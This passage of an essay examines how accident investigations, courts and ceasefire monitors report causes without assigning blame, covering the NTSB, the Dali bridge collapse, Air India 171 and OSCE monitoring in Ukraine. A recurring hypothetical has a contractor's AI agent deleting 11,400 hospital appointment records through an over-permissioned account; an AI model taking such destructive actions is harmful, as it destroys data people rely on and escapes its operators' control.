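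The United States treats the facts found in an accident investigation differently from the conclusions. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Read literally, this could exclude nearly everything the agency writes. The NTSB's regulations, 49 CFR Part 835, narrow the bar by distinguishing two kinds of document. A "Board accident report" contains the determinations of the agency's presidentially appointed members, including the probable cause, and the bar applies to it. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's work, and the NTSB does not object to its use in court.

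The regulations treat investigators similarly. Investigators may testify in a damages suit by deposition or in written answers, but not at the trial. They can describe what they found but must decline to give expert opinions. In the hospital case, the sentences on the event and its attribution would probably go into a staff report that a jury could see. The sentence about the missing restriction on the agent's account would be part of the Board's conclusions, so the hospital's lawyers would have to prove it again with their own witness.

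The American rule gives litigants the facts that only the official investigators could collect, while keeping the prestige of a federal agency's conclusion about the cause from deciding the case. The rule is weakest where fact and opinion are hard to separate. Investigators may testify to "factual evaluations" in their reports, and an engineer's evaluation that a bolt broke from metal fatigue comes close to stating the accident's cause. The statute also mentions only civil actions for damages, so it does not stop a prosecutor from offering the Board's report in a criminal trial.

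British law protects a shipping report more fully than the AAIB report in *Rogers v Hoyle*. Under 2012 regulations, courts cannot admit material that inspectors obtained with their legal powers and included in a marine accident report if one purpose of the proceedings is to attribute or apportion liability or blame. A court can make an exception. The UK Government's draft replacement, the *Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2025* (2025), defines such cases as "judicial proceedings concerning liability", a term that covers both criminal and civil cases.

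The draft would widen the bar to anything the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents publishes as a result of a safety investigation, however the inspectors obtained the information. A court could lift the bar after considering whether the public interest in justice outweighs the harm to future investigations or to relations with other countries. Inspectors summoned to court would not have to give opinions or pass on information from the investigation unless the court ordered it. An American court can hear the staff's factual report without an order, whereas a British court would need one even for undisputed facts such as the weather.

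The draft would give the police more access to evidence. The Chief Inspector could give them physical objects, photographs of the scene and some recordings, as long as the police had the power to collect that evidence themselves. The list does not include witness statements or data from the ship's voyage data recorder, the maritime counterpart of an aircraft's black box. The published text has no number, and the dates on which it becomes law and comes into force are blank. The 2012 regulations apply until ministers make the new ones and bring them into force.

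### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

The container ship *Dali* lost electrical power twice while leaving Baltimore early on 26 March 2024. Without propulsion or proper steering, it drifted into a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who had been repairing the road surface.

The NTSB's members met in November 2025 to decide the probable cause. They traced the first blackout to a single loose signal wire. The position of its label had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal, and it eventually lost contact. The Board also criticised the operator for using a flushing pump to supply fuel to the generators, because the pump did not restart by itself after the first blackout, which led to the second. It found that the bridge had no adequate protection against a vessel of that size, and that the Maryland Transportation Authority had never done the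 vulnerability assessment that would have revealed the danger. It also found that nobody had an effective way to warn the road crew in time.

Both sides in the damages litigation would have liked to use parts of the Board's report in court. The finding about the wire helps Maryland, which is claiming for the bridge, while the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, could point to the finding about the state's own transport authority. Section 1154(b) keeps both findings out, so it favours neither side in itself, but it raises everyone's costs because each party has to pay experts to reconstruct causes that the Board has already explained in public.

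The litigants still had plenty of evidence. In September 2024 the NTSB released staff documents describing a loose cable in the electrical system and a test in which disconnecting it caused a blackout. A court can consider such factual reports, and the claimants' experts can base opinions on them. The parties could also demand maintenance records from the companies and question the crew under oath.

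The Justice Department sued the two companies in September 2024 over the cost of the emergency response and of clearing the channel, alleging that they had neglected the ship's electrical system. The companies settled for about $102 million the next month, more than a year before the Board announced a probable cause. The FBI had boarded the ship in April 2024 as part of a criminal inquiry, so three parts of the same government were examining the same wiring for different purposes.

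The largest dispute concerns an 1851 law that lets shipowners limit what they owe to the value of the ship and its cargo fees after the accident. The companies asked for a limit of about $43.7 million, while Maryland's estimate for a new bridge had risen to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion by late 2025. The limit does not apply if the owner knew, or should have known, of the negligence or defect that caused the loss. At the end of 2025 the case was still pending in federal court in Baltimore, with a trial on limitation scheduled for June 2026. Even if the judge could read the Board's report as evidence, it would be little help in deciding whether the limit applies. A loose wire explains the blackout, but the limit depends on what managers ashore knew about the ship, and company emails and inspection records are better evidence of that.

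### When the crash may have been an attack

The rules described so far are based on the assumption that safety investigators and prosecutors both want to find out what happened. That assumption is least likely to hold when someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. Under the current Annex 13, an investigator who suspects "unlawful interference", which includes sabotage and hijacking, must immediately alert the security authorities, but the annex does not require the investigator to stop work.

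ICAO amended the annex on 27 March 2026 because of doubts about whether investigators could finish their work in such cases. It did not name the accidents it had in mind, but the downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020 illustrates the conflict of interest. Iranian forces shot the plane down near Tehran, and Iran was responsible for the safety investigation because it crashed there.

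Under the amendment's guidance, a state with an actual or perceived conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation. It may also invite ICAO or uninvolved states to observe, and release verified facts early. ICAO's council also approved a clarification that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay, because some authorities had read the existing text as permitting restrictions. The Council of the European Union had decided ten days earlier that its members should vote for the amendment. States have until 23 November 2028 to bring their laws into line.

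National laws differ on how far an attack should displace the safety investigation. In the United States, the NTSB gives up priority to the FBI if the Attorney General determines that a crash may have been an intentional crime, but it can continue its own investigation. The UK Government's draft rules for shipping exclude acts intended to cause harm from the definition of an accident. A deliberate sinking would therefore fall outside those rules, even if the ship's lifeboats also failed and other ships carry the same model.

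ICAO's approach is better for prevention, because investigators can learn something about escape slides or airspace warnings from a crash, whoever caused it. But it says only that states "may" delegate an investigation or include outside observers, so the government with the most to hide still decides whether to let anyone else investigate.

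## Why causal findings and word choice imply fault

Even when a report is kept out of court, a widow, a shipowner or a journalist who learns from it what caused an accident will usually form a view of who was to blame. The maritime rules account for this. Under clause 1.2 of the Casualty Investigation Code (IMO, 2008), states should report causes in full even though readers may infer blame or liability from them. IMO's *Code for the Investigation of Marine Casualties and Incidents* (1997) already included the instruction that investigators "should not refrain from fully reporting the causes" on the grounds that readers might draw such inferences. The word "ideally" in the 1997 code also qualified its rule against blame. By 2008 the IMO had dropped that word but kept the instruction to report causes fully. Canadian law gives the country's Transportation Safety Board nearly the same instruction.

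Britain's 2012 marine regulations go further. Regulation 5, *Objective of a safety investigation*, makes prevention the sole objective. An investigation may not determine liability, and it may not apportion blame "except so far as is necessary to achieve its objective".

The exception makes sense because the right remedy can depend on whether somebody behaved badly. Suppose a ship runs aground after the officer on watch switched off an alarm. If the alarm sounded falsely every few minutes, almost any officer might have silenced it, and the owner should replace it. If it worked well and the officer silenced it to sleep, replacing it would achieve nothing. An inspector can't decide whether to recommend a new alarm without judging the officer's conduct to some extent. Knowing who must pay for the hull wouldn't help the inspector decide, which may be why the regulation has no matching exception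 for liability.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

Investigators can influence how strongly a causal finding points at one party, because they choose its format. In the United States, the NTSB's members vote on a statement of "probable cause", usually a sentence or two, to which they can add contributing factors. In the *Dali* case, they named the loss of electrical power from the loose wire as the probable cause of the collision and listed the bridge's lack of protection as contributing to its collapse. The six men would probably have survived if either condition had been absent, so the two rank equally on a counterfactual test. The format still places the loss of power above the lack of protection, and a hurried reader will blame the ship.

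The Canadian board publishes a list of "findings as to causes and contributing factors" without singling out one as the main cause. Under a separate heading, it lists hazards it found during the investigation but could not link to the accident. A list makes it harder to blame one party, though readers looking for someone to blame can still focus on the only item that mentions a person.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau also lists contributing factors, but it has set a numerical threshold for including them. It defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, and in 2008 guidance it interpreted this as a probability above 66 per cent. A civil court needs only to find something more likely than not. A maintenance error with a 60 per cent chance of having mattered could therefore satisfy a court on causation but fall below the bureau's threshold,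 although the bureau can report it as something that increased risk. The higher threshold protects people from blame on thin evidence, but readers may take a party's absence from the list as proof that the party did nothing wrong.

In a standard notice in its reports, the bureau undertakes to balance its use of adverse comment (material that reflects badly on a person or organisation) against the need to explain, fairly and properly, what happened and why. Like clause 1.2, the notice allows for some criticism.

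A badly designed format can also add blame that investigators never intended. The IMO collects casualty data from states in fixed categories. In the IMO's *Proposal for a new output to revise MSC MEPC.3Circ.4Rev.1* (2026), a group including the Bahamas and Canada complained that these categories do not fit the language of no-blame investigations. States can record an error but cannot link it to the conditions or the organisation behind it, so nobody traces errors to flaws in equipment or procedures, and the remedies stay generic. If a form has a box for the officer's mistake but none for the alarm that kept going off, the mistake is the only explanation a state can record. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae reported in 2018 that the style of an accident report changes the actions readers recommend, so style affects prevention as well as reputations.

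### "She toppled the candle"

Changing a few verbs can have a similar effect. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students an account of a restaurant fire that began when a Mrs Smith's napkin touched a candle. About half the students read a version with agentive sentences, in which a person does something to an object ("she toppled the candle"). The rest read a version with non-agentive sentences, in which the object is the subject ("the candle toppled"). Students who read the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also said she should pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, $935 compared with $689.

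In a second study, 179 students also learned how an independent panel had rated her blame on a scale from 0 to 8. The agentive wording still added $153 to what they charged her. Students told that the panel had given her a 7 charged her about $549 more than those told it had given her a 1. An explicit judgement of fault thus had a much larger effect than the wording, but it did not cancel the wording's effect.

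These results need not show bias. "She toppled the candle" attributes the fall to a person, which "the candle toppled" does not, and someone who learns more about what a person did may reasonably blame that person more. Fausey and Boroditsky's third study partly addresses this objection. They asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Nearly all had already heard of the incident, and many watched the video before or after reading about it. People who read that Timberlake tore the costume gave him 39 per cent of the blame, while those who read that the costume tore gave him 30 per cent. The effect did not differ reliably between those who watched the video and those who only read, even though the viewers could see whose hand it was.

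Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. Trials with the phrase "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those with "it broke". They point out that this may be because people used agentive language more often about defendants who were guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives some support to that explanation. Participants who watched an event and thought the outcome intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs when describing it in their own words. It is therefore reasonable to treat an investigator's verbs as a clue to the investigator's private opinion.

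Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, reran the first two studies and found the effect again among English speakers in the United States. Croatian students who read the story in their own language showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, tested descriptions of 13 accidents, written in Croatian, on 462 people. The wording affected blame in four of the accidents and punishment in none. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found effects on both blame and payment among American undergraduates, along with an effect of the protagonist's race.

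The effect is therefore fairly well established for English speakers reading about Mrs Smith, but it is doubtful that it applies to accidents in general. Investigators whose reports are translated cannot assume that carefully chosen English verbs will have the same effect in other languages.

In reports about software, the subject of a sentence may also be a machine, which nobody can sue. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about a fictional medical chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. In the agentive version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure", while in the other it was a tool that generated the recommendation. On a scale up to 100, they rated the chatbot's responsibility at an average of 49.9 with the agentive wording and 49.1 without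 it.

Petersen and Almor found differences only when they took the students' experience with AI into account. Students with little experience held the chatbot more responsible under the agentive wording. The analysis also suggested that this wording made students hold the company less responsible, but the raw average for the company was slightly higher with the agentive wording (72.1) than without it (69.3). Only one version contained the word "error", so the two differed in more than grammar. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that writing "the agent deleted the records" helps the company that built the agent.

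### Blame inside the word "cause"

An investigator who avoids agentive verbs still has to write about causes, and the word "cause" may itself imply blame. ICAO can define "causes" so that identifying them implies no fault, but most readers have never seen the definition. Sytsma, Willemsen and Reuter (2023), in *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility*, tested the word's ordinary meaning. They asked English speakers whether someone would contradict herself if she said that John caused a file to be deleted, then added that she was not saying John was to blame for it.

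Seventy-two people rated whether statements were contradictory on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Saying that someone caused an outcome but was not to blame for it received an average of 7.06, close to the 7.24 for calling something a lake but denying that it consisted of water. Saying that someone caused an outcome but had not wanted it averaged 1.90. A separate group, asked about "at fault" instead of "to blame", gave an average of 6.59.

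Sytsma and his co-authors ran a pilot study with 100 people to check whether participants had only failed to think of an excuse for John. The new participants were told that he had never received the email announcing a policy against deleting files. They still rated it contradictory to say that he caused the deletion but was not responsible for it, with an average of 6.18. With a different statement and excuse, the average fell to 4.16, below the middle of the scale, so people can sometimes separate cause from responsibility, depending on the context.

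These bare sentences, with one named person as the only cause, are about the hardest case for an investigator. A report with six contributing factors might imply less blame. But the result still counts against relying on disclaimers, because a notice on page one denying any intention to blame is like the second half of the test sentence, which most participants thought contradicted the first.

Blame can also come before the causal judgement. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Mark Alicke described a man who crashed his car while speeding home. Participants were more inclined to name the driver as the main cause if he had been hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he had been hurrying to hide their anniversary present, although his motive made no difference to the physics of the crash. Investigators face the same temptation when they decide which of an accident's many causes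 to include in the report. A fixed threshold such as the Australian bureau's offers some protection because investigators apply the same test to every factor, but it can't help with a factor that nobody considered.

### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau released a preliminary report a month later. The investigators found that both engines' fuel-control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff, starving the engines of fuel, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026). They did not establish why the switches moved. They paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other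 denied doing so, but they did not identify which pilot said what.

The investigators' wording was careful by the standards of the experiments. They wrote that the switches "transitioned", a verb that needs no person, and they named no cause. The Airline Pilots' Association of India nevertheless objected that the inquiry was presuming the pilots' guilt. A pilot normally has to lift each of these switches before moving it, so most people will imagine someone doing so. In the only exchange the investigators disclosed, one pilot assumed that the other had moved the switches. The investigators didn't quote the pilots' actual words or identify the speakers, so readers could also attribute the lines to whichever pilot they already suspected.

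Leaving the exchange out would probably not have helped the pilots. Readers would still have known that the switches had moved, and they would have had no denial to weigh against the obvious inference that a pilot moved them.

Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father asked India's Supreme Court for a separate, independent investigation. He said that officials from the bureau had visited his home and implied that his son had cut off the fuel. In November 2025 the judges assured him that nobody could blame his son and, correctly, that the preliminary report had not done so. But he was complaining about what people had taken the report to mean.

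In July 2026 the bureau told the court that it had transcribed the cockpit recording and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. Investigators who want to know why a switch moved have good reason to examine the crew's state of mind, but the phrase is unlikely to reassure a grieving family. The bureau also said that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevented it from giving cockpit recordings to the public or any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The rule protects the pilots' last words from publication, but it also stops their families and colleagues from checking the paraphrase against the recording.

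Jain (2026) reported in *Air India Crash* that the court called on the government to let the Federation of Indian Pilots submit material to the investigators. The government agreed that the investigators could consider it if they found this necessary.

A day later the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel-control switch, according to the news agency IANS in *Air India Crash* (2026). The manufacturer's facility in Seattle was still examining the thrust control module. The finding about the lock mentions no person, but it weakened the pilots' position because a faulty lock was one explanation that would have cleared them. The press had already reduced the case to two explanations, as in India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). Readers who see only two possibilities will take evidence that the aircraft was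 not at fault as evidence that the crew was.

On 30 November 2026 the pilots' federation sent the bureau a letter asking it to examine the aircraft's full technical history, including what the federation described as a serious electrical and fire incident in January 2022. According to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation said it was not suggesting that the incident had necessarily caused or contributed to the crash. The request was reasonable, but Boeing or Air India's engineers could object to the letter much as the pilots objected to the preliminary report, because it mentioned a damaging fact in connection with the crash while disclaiming the inference that the two were linked.

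The inquiry has run late. In July the government promised to give the court a draft of the final report, in a sealed cover, in the first week of October. On 18 November it told the judges that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the petitioner's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, pointed out that the final report was still not public. The countries taking part have to comment on the draft before the bureau finalises it. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) noted that there was no publication date at the start of December.

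### One deletion, six sentences

An author can report facts without judging fault, because judging fault means comparing someone's conduct with a standard, and the author can leave that comparison out. Readers may still assign blame, as they did after the Flight 171 report, even though it used neutral verbs and left the cause open. That is strong evidence against a broader claim that defenders of no-blame reporting sometimes seem to make, that an author can state facts in a way that leads no reader to blame anyone.

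The hospital case shows how much choice this gives an author. Suppose the hospital's IT staff gave the agent's account permission to delete records, and the contractor ran the agent without asking for narrower permissions.

| Sentence | What the author has committed to | Where a reader is likely to look for blame |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor carelessly let its agent wipe out 11,400 appointments. | Fault | The contractor |
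| The contractor failed to restrict the agent's permissions. | An omission, and a duty that "failed" takes for granted | The contractor, although the hospital granted the permission |
| The agent deleted 11,400 appointment records. | Attribution | The software, and perhaps its developer |
| The loss would probably not have happened if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete records. | Cause | Whoever granted the permission |
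| The hospital granted the permission, the contractor did not ask for a narrower one, and the loss would probably not have happened without it. | Cause, with the acts of both parties | Both, in proportions that the reader must decide |
| Between 02:10 and 02:14, 11,400 appointment records disappeared. | Event | Nobody named, though anyone who knows that an agent was running will suspect it |

Only the first sentence is an open judgment of the contractor, but the second is close to one. Omissions are difficult to report neutrally. Many people did not restrict the agent's permissions that night, including the hospital's cooks, and the contractor's omission is recorded only because someone expected the contractor to act. Changing "failed to" to "did not" softens the sentence but still implies that expectation.

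A better fix is to state the source of the expectation: "The developer's instructions advised customers to restrict the account, and the contractor did not do so." Readers can then check the instructions, or argue that nobody in the trade follows them. This wording comes very close to assigning fault, but it doesn't say that the contractor should have followed the advice. Adding "allegedly", as editors of the AI Incident Database do for the parties they name, shows that the author does not vouch for the claim, but readers will still suspect the same party.

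An author who declines to judge still has to choose which of these sentences to print, and the contractor and the hospital will want different ones. The author can treat them alike by using the same verb for both, and should write that they "failed" to restrict the permission only when able to point to a duty to restrict it.

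## How ceasefire monitors report violations without naming the violator

Most sentences about shelling in the reports of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine did not name who had fired, so the monitors seldom had to choose between "failed to" and "did not". They recorded where and when shells landed, what kind of weapon had fired them and from which direction. The mission published these findings almost daily from April 2014 until March 2022, and a reader with a map could often work out who was responsible.

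### How an explosion became an entry

The OSCE created the mission with instructions to work impartially and transparently and to "establish and report facts" about specific incidents. The war in eastern Ukraine had not yet begun, so there was no ceasefire to monitor. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 introduced one, and the mission monitored it under its old mandate. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), a policy brief based partly on interviews with former staff and officials, points out that the agreements defined neither a ceasefire violation nor the exact line between the two sides.

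The mission therefore needed its own rule, and it chose to count every use of a weapon as a violation, whether a shot, a burst or an explosion, as its spokesperson explained in Ukrinform's *SMM explains how it records ceasefire violations*. Monitors can apply this rule by ear, without knowing who fired or why. The drawback is that return fire counts as much as the first shot, and a machine-gun burst over an empty field counts as much as a shell that hits a house.

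The OSCE's study of the mission's first five years, *A Peaceful Presence* (2021), reprints a typical entry. On 11 August 2016, monitors in government-held Avdiivka heard 25 explosions they could not identify and numerous bursts of small-arms and heavy machine-gun fire, 3 to 5 km away to the south and south-east. The entry records the place, date, distance, direction and some of the weapons, but not whose weapons they were.

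Staff at the head office in Kyiv collated what the teams sent in. The mission's standard was to corroborate facts directly and through several sources, so if monitors had only one person's word for an event, the report either omitted it or presented it as that person's claim. Diplomats from the country chairing the OSCE that year then cleared every report before it was published.

The mission recorded over 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021, according to Friedrich and Mackiewicz. By the time it suspended its monitoring, it had published at least 2,887 reports, 2,432 of them daily. In 2017 it counted 401,336 violations, or about 1,100 a day. The OSCE calls this counting "an imperfect science". Monitors could not be everywhere and did not patrol at night, so the mission added drones and cameras. In 2020 and 2021, cameras registered up to a third of all violations. A rise in the figures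 could therefore mean more shooting or a new camera at a busy spot.

### Eleven craters at Sartana

In August 2015 shells hit Sartana, a government-held village 15 km north-east of Mariupol, and OSCE monitors examined the craters. A shell that lands at an angle scatters earth and fragments unevenly, so the crater's shape shows the direction the shell came from. The crater's size and the fragments in it help to identify the calibre. The OSCE's daily report for 17 August gives the monitors' findings, and each can be traced to its source.

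| What the monitors reported | How they knew |
|---|---|
| Artillery rounds of 122 or 152 mm caused the craters | Their own analysis of 11 craters |
| Most of the rounds came from the east | The same analysis |
| Two civilians died | Residents told them, and the morgue in Mariupol confirmed it |
| Six people had injuries | Residents told them, and they checked at two hospitals |
| The shelling happened late the previous night | The mayor of Mariupol told them |
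| The shelling damaged 54 houses and destroyed five of them | The mayor again; the monitors themselves saw 25 damaged homes |

The monitors did not reconcile the mayor's 54 houses with their own 25. They printed both figures and made it clear which was his.

They also did not say who had fired. But in the next paragraph they listed what the mission's drones had seen around Mariupol that day, including four towed artillery pieces under camouflage netting at Zaichenko, 26 km north-east of the city. Zaichenko was in territory held by the Russian-backed, self-declared "Donetsk People's Republic" ("DPR"). Euromaidan Press, a pro-Ukrainian outlet, noted that Zaichenko lies directly east of Sartana and told its readers that it was "easy to do the maths from there".

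The inference is good but has gaps. The monitors did not give the calibre of the guns at Zaichenko or the time of the drone sighting. A crater is a better guide to direction than to distance, and the government also held some ground further east than Sartana. The fire came only "mostly" from the east, which leaves a few rounds unexplained. Even without these doubts, a reader could attribute the shelling only to a side of the front line, and could not tell from the entry whether the crew were local fighters or Russian soldiers, or who gave the order.

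Someone recording the hospital incident could do the same. They would give the time of the delete commands and the account that sent them in one paragraph, and note in another that the contractor's agent used that account. The reader would infer that the agent sent the commands.

The mission described shelling of the other side in the same way. On the same day, in "DPR"-held Krasnyi Partizan, monitors analysed eight of 15 craters and concluded that Grad rockets had come from the west-north-west, the direction of government lines. They found damage to a school and a kindergarten. The reasoning that readers could use to infer who had shelled Sartana would point to the Ukrainian side here. This consistency is probably the best feature of the method, because the monitors could show each side that they reported the other's shelling in the same way.

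### When the mission came close to naming a side

The mission had gone further in January 2015, after rockets hit a residential district of Mariupol. Monitors arrived about an hour after the first barrage, saw seven dead civilians and counted 19 rocket strikes. Hospitals and the emergency service reported at least 20 deaths. In its OSCE spot report (a report on a single incident) of 24 January 2015, the mission assessed that Grad rockets had come from the area of Oktyabr and larger Uragan rockets from the area of Zaichenko, and added that the "DPR" controlled both areas.

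The monitors still had not written that the "DPR" fired the rockets, but they had said in one sentence where the fire came from and who held that territory, so readers could infer who was responsible without checking a map. Kyiv Post ran the headline *OSCE says Kremlin-backed fighters to blame for Mariupol shelling*, although the article began with the more careful claim that the attack came from the insurgents' territory. A Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters that the militants' responsibility was clear, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Andriy Lysenko*. In *Ukraine Live Day 341*, a running commentary on the war, Fitzpatrick and Vaux remarked that the mission typically avoided directly blaming either side but could not have been clearer this time.

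The four guns that the drone spotted under netting in August were at Zaichenko, and the same drone flights found three artillery pieces at Oktyabr. So there was artillery at both places almost seven months after the mission had publicly identified them as the source of a massacre, even though a new ceasefire agreement had been signed in between. One case cannot show that naming places never deters anyone, since the rocket launchers may have left and other guns arrived. But it is some evidence against the view that the mission's main fault was vagueness.

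The mission also named a party when it did not have to work out who had fired. In the August report it listed 18 tanks in "DPR" areas where the Minsk agreements did not allow them, and a military-type truck towing a mortar on the government side. Monitors could see who was restricting their movement, so the mission reported that "DPR" "police" in Donetsk had ordered them back to their residence and that a Ukrainian commander had twice refused to let them through at Zolote.

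### Consent, access and safety

The OSCE says its mission did not name violators because it had to be impartial, which still required it to report every relevant detail it could establish. Some member states wanted the mission to assign blame directly. Others already cited its reports in Vienna to blame each other, which led to intense debates even though the monitors had not said who was responsible.

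Three practical worries lay behind the principle. The first was consent, because the mission's mandate needed repeated renewal and Russia could block it. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022) reports that the OSCE closed the mission after the states failed to reach consensus on an extension on 31 March 2022. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that Russia voted against the extension. Russia might well have blocked renewal sooner if the monitors had named Russian or Russian-backed units throughout the mission's eight years.

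The monitors also had to worry about access. The OSCE reported that "DPR" members and a Russian officer accompanied them when they examined mortar craters in "DPR"-held Pikuzy. The monitors gave the direction of fire as west-north-west and did not name who had fired. They probably could not have made such visits after a week of accusing the "DPR" of violations.

The monitors' safety was also a concern, since they were unarmed civilians. Armed groups took eight of them hostage in 2014, and the paramedic Joseph Stone was killed in April 2017. One August evening, mortar rounds landed within 200 metres of a monitors' base in Schastia.

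UNIAN's *OSCE SMM evacuates forward patrol base in Schastia due to shelling* quotes the mission as saying that the rounds came from an undetermined distance to the south. The mission applied its rule of not naming the violator even when its own staff were under fire.

These worries were real, but the monitors still faced the restrictions their chief complained of, and anger from residents, even though they withheld names. In August 2015 in Panteleimonivka, another "DPR"-held village with fresh craters, about 50 people screamed at the monitors and blamed the mission, and three threatened to harm them. Most of the monitors' armed escort left. After half an hour, the crowd let the monitors analyse two craters.

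The mission also used its access to support repairs, a benefit missed by people who judge it only by whether its reports deterred shelling. Between 2017 and 2019 it sent out 6,700 patrols in support of 278 repair projects, many of which needed both sides to stop shooting while engineers fixed a water pipe or a power line. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) calls these short truces critical for repairs and humanitarian access. An organisation that had publicly accused one side would have found such truces harder to arrange.

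Naming the sides can also produce misleading statistics when monitors inspect one side more than the other. According to the August report, monitors had revisited eight Ukrainian weapons-storage sites but only two belonging to the "DPR". They found 44 previously recorded weapons missing from the Ukrainian sites and two from the "DPR" sites. Ranking the sides by missing weapons would have made Ukraine look over twenty times worse, at least partly because monitors had checked more of its sites. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that restrictions led the mission to overemphasise areas under government control. Published totals for each side would therefore have rewarded whichever side kept monitors out. This objection applies to totals and is much weaker against naming the culprit in a single, well-investigated attack.

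Naval warnings also often leave out the culprit, so fear of losing access cannot be the only reason for doing so. UK Maritime Trade Operations, a Royal Navy office, takes reports from merchant ships in the Red Sea, the Gulf and the Indian Ocean and passes warnings to other vessels. After Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in late 2023, a typical notice gave the time and position, the captain's account of an "unknown projectile", the condition of the crew, and the fact that authorities were investigating. The office does not need the attacker's permission to publish, but it has to warn other captains quickly, before anyone has examined the debris, and the advice to take care is much the same whoever fired. The case for leaving out the attacker is weaker when attackers pick ships by owner or destination, as the Houthis said they did, because a captain then has to know who is shooting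 to judge whether his own ship is a target.

### Missing names and missing penalties

Verjee (2022) argued in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* that monitoring in Ukraine was substantially weakened because the mission could not attribute responsibility for violations and because nobody acted on them. In a passage that Friedrich and Mackiewicz quote, he conceded that attribution would probably have made the mission's work harder, but thought it might have shown the two sides that violations had consequences. Friedrich and Mackiewicz add that attribution could have forced some accountability on Russia, which denied direct involvement in the war and presented itself as a mediator in some of the talks.

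Russian negotiators also repeatedly raised individual violations, even in calls between heads of state, to support their claim that Ukraine was not complying. A finding on who had fired might have settled some of these arguments, but Russia could equally have disputed the finding and spent the next meeting arguing about it.

In Ukraine these failures occurred together, so it is difficult to tell how much harm each did. The most useful evidence comes from violations where responsibility was already clear. It was clear for the tanks and the blocked roads, and nearly so for the Mariupol attack. The OSCE reports that the signatories of the Minsk agreements rarely took remedial action even in such cases, including when the violation had endangered the mission's staff. If naming the party had been enough, breaches of these kinds should have become rare, but they did not. A former member of the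 mission told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations did not matter without political follow-up.

The lack of penalties was therefore probably the bigger problem. But penalizing one side requires first attributing violations to it. Ukraine's allies could have used a clear public finding to justify their own penalties outside the Minsk system, and a million unattributed violations gave them little help in doing so. The critics are right that attribution was necessary, but the mission's experience gives little reason to think it would have been enough.

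### What armies can learn from a report

About a third of the more than 2,000 ceasefires reached worldwide between 1989 and 2018 provided for outside monitors. Ceasefires with credible monitoring tend to last longer, perhaps partly because armies that accept monitors are more serious about stopping. The experiences of more than 100 monitors and the records of missions in Kosovo and South Sudan suggest that a report can create opportunities for the parties to comply and, unintentionally, to break the rules.

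An OSCE mission monitored the ceasefire between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) from November 1998 to March 1999. It wrote at least 91 daily reports but published none of them, and it sometimes named a party and said what that party should do. In January 1999 it arranged for the KLA to free eight captured Yugoslav soldiers, then recorded that it expected the extra Yugoslav troops sent to the area to return to barracks, though the ceasefire terms did not explicitly require this. That month the monitors also asked for access to detention facilities on both sides, though the agreement did not mention this. The request gave the KLA something specific to comply with, and by mid-February the monitors had got into one of its facilities.

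Monitors in South Sudan, where civil war broke out in late 2013, did much the same. In 2018 they asked the parties for the size of their forces, map coordinates and the phone numbers of commanders on the ground. A commander can obey or refuse a specific request like that, but he can claim for years that he is honouring a general promise of restraint.

The same reports showed the parties where the monitors were weak. In October 2022, soldiers in South Sudan denied monitors entry to a site at Wunaliet where forces were meant to assemble. The monitors reported the refusal and noted that their last visit had been 20 months earlier. They had sent a letter of complaint and received no answer. Any other commander reading this could estimate how often monitors were likely to visit and see that little would happen if he refused them entry.

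In Kosovo, Yugoslav police threatened to obstruct aid convoys after monitors escorted one in March 1999, and the mission put the threat in its daily report. The police learned from this that the monitors cared about convoys, which made convoys a possible source of leverage. In February, monitors had also noticed preparations to demolish roads and bridges, but they did not express outright concern for another month, while the preparations continued. We know what the reports revealed in these cases, but not whether any officer read them and changed his plans as a result.

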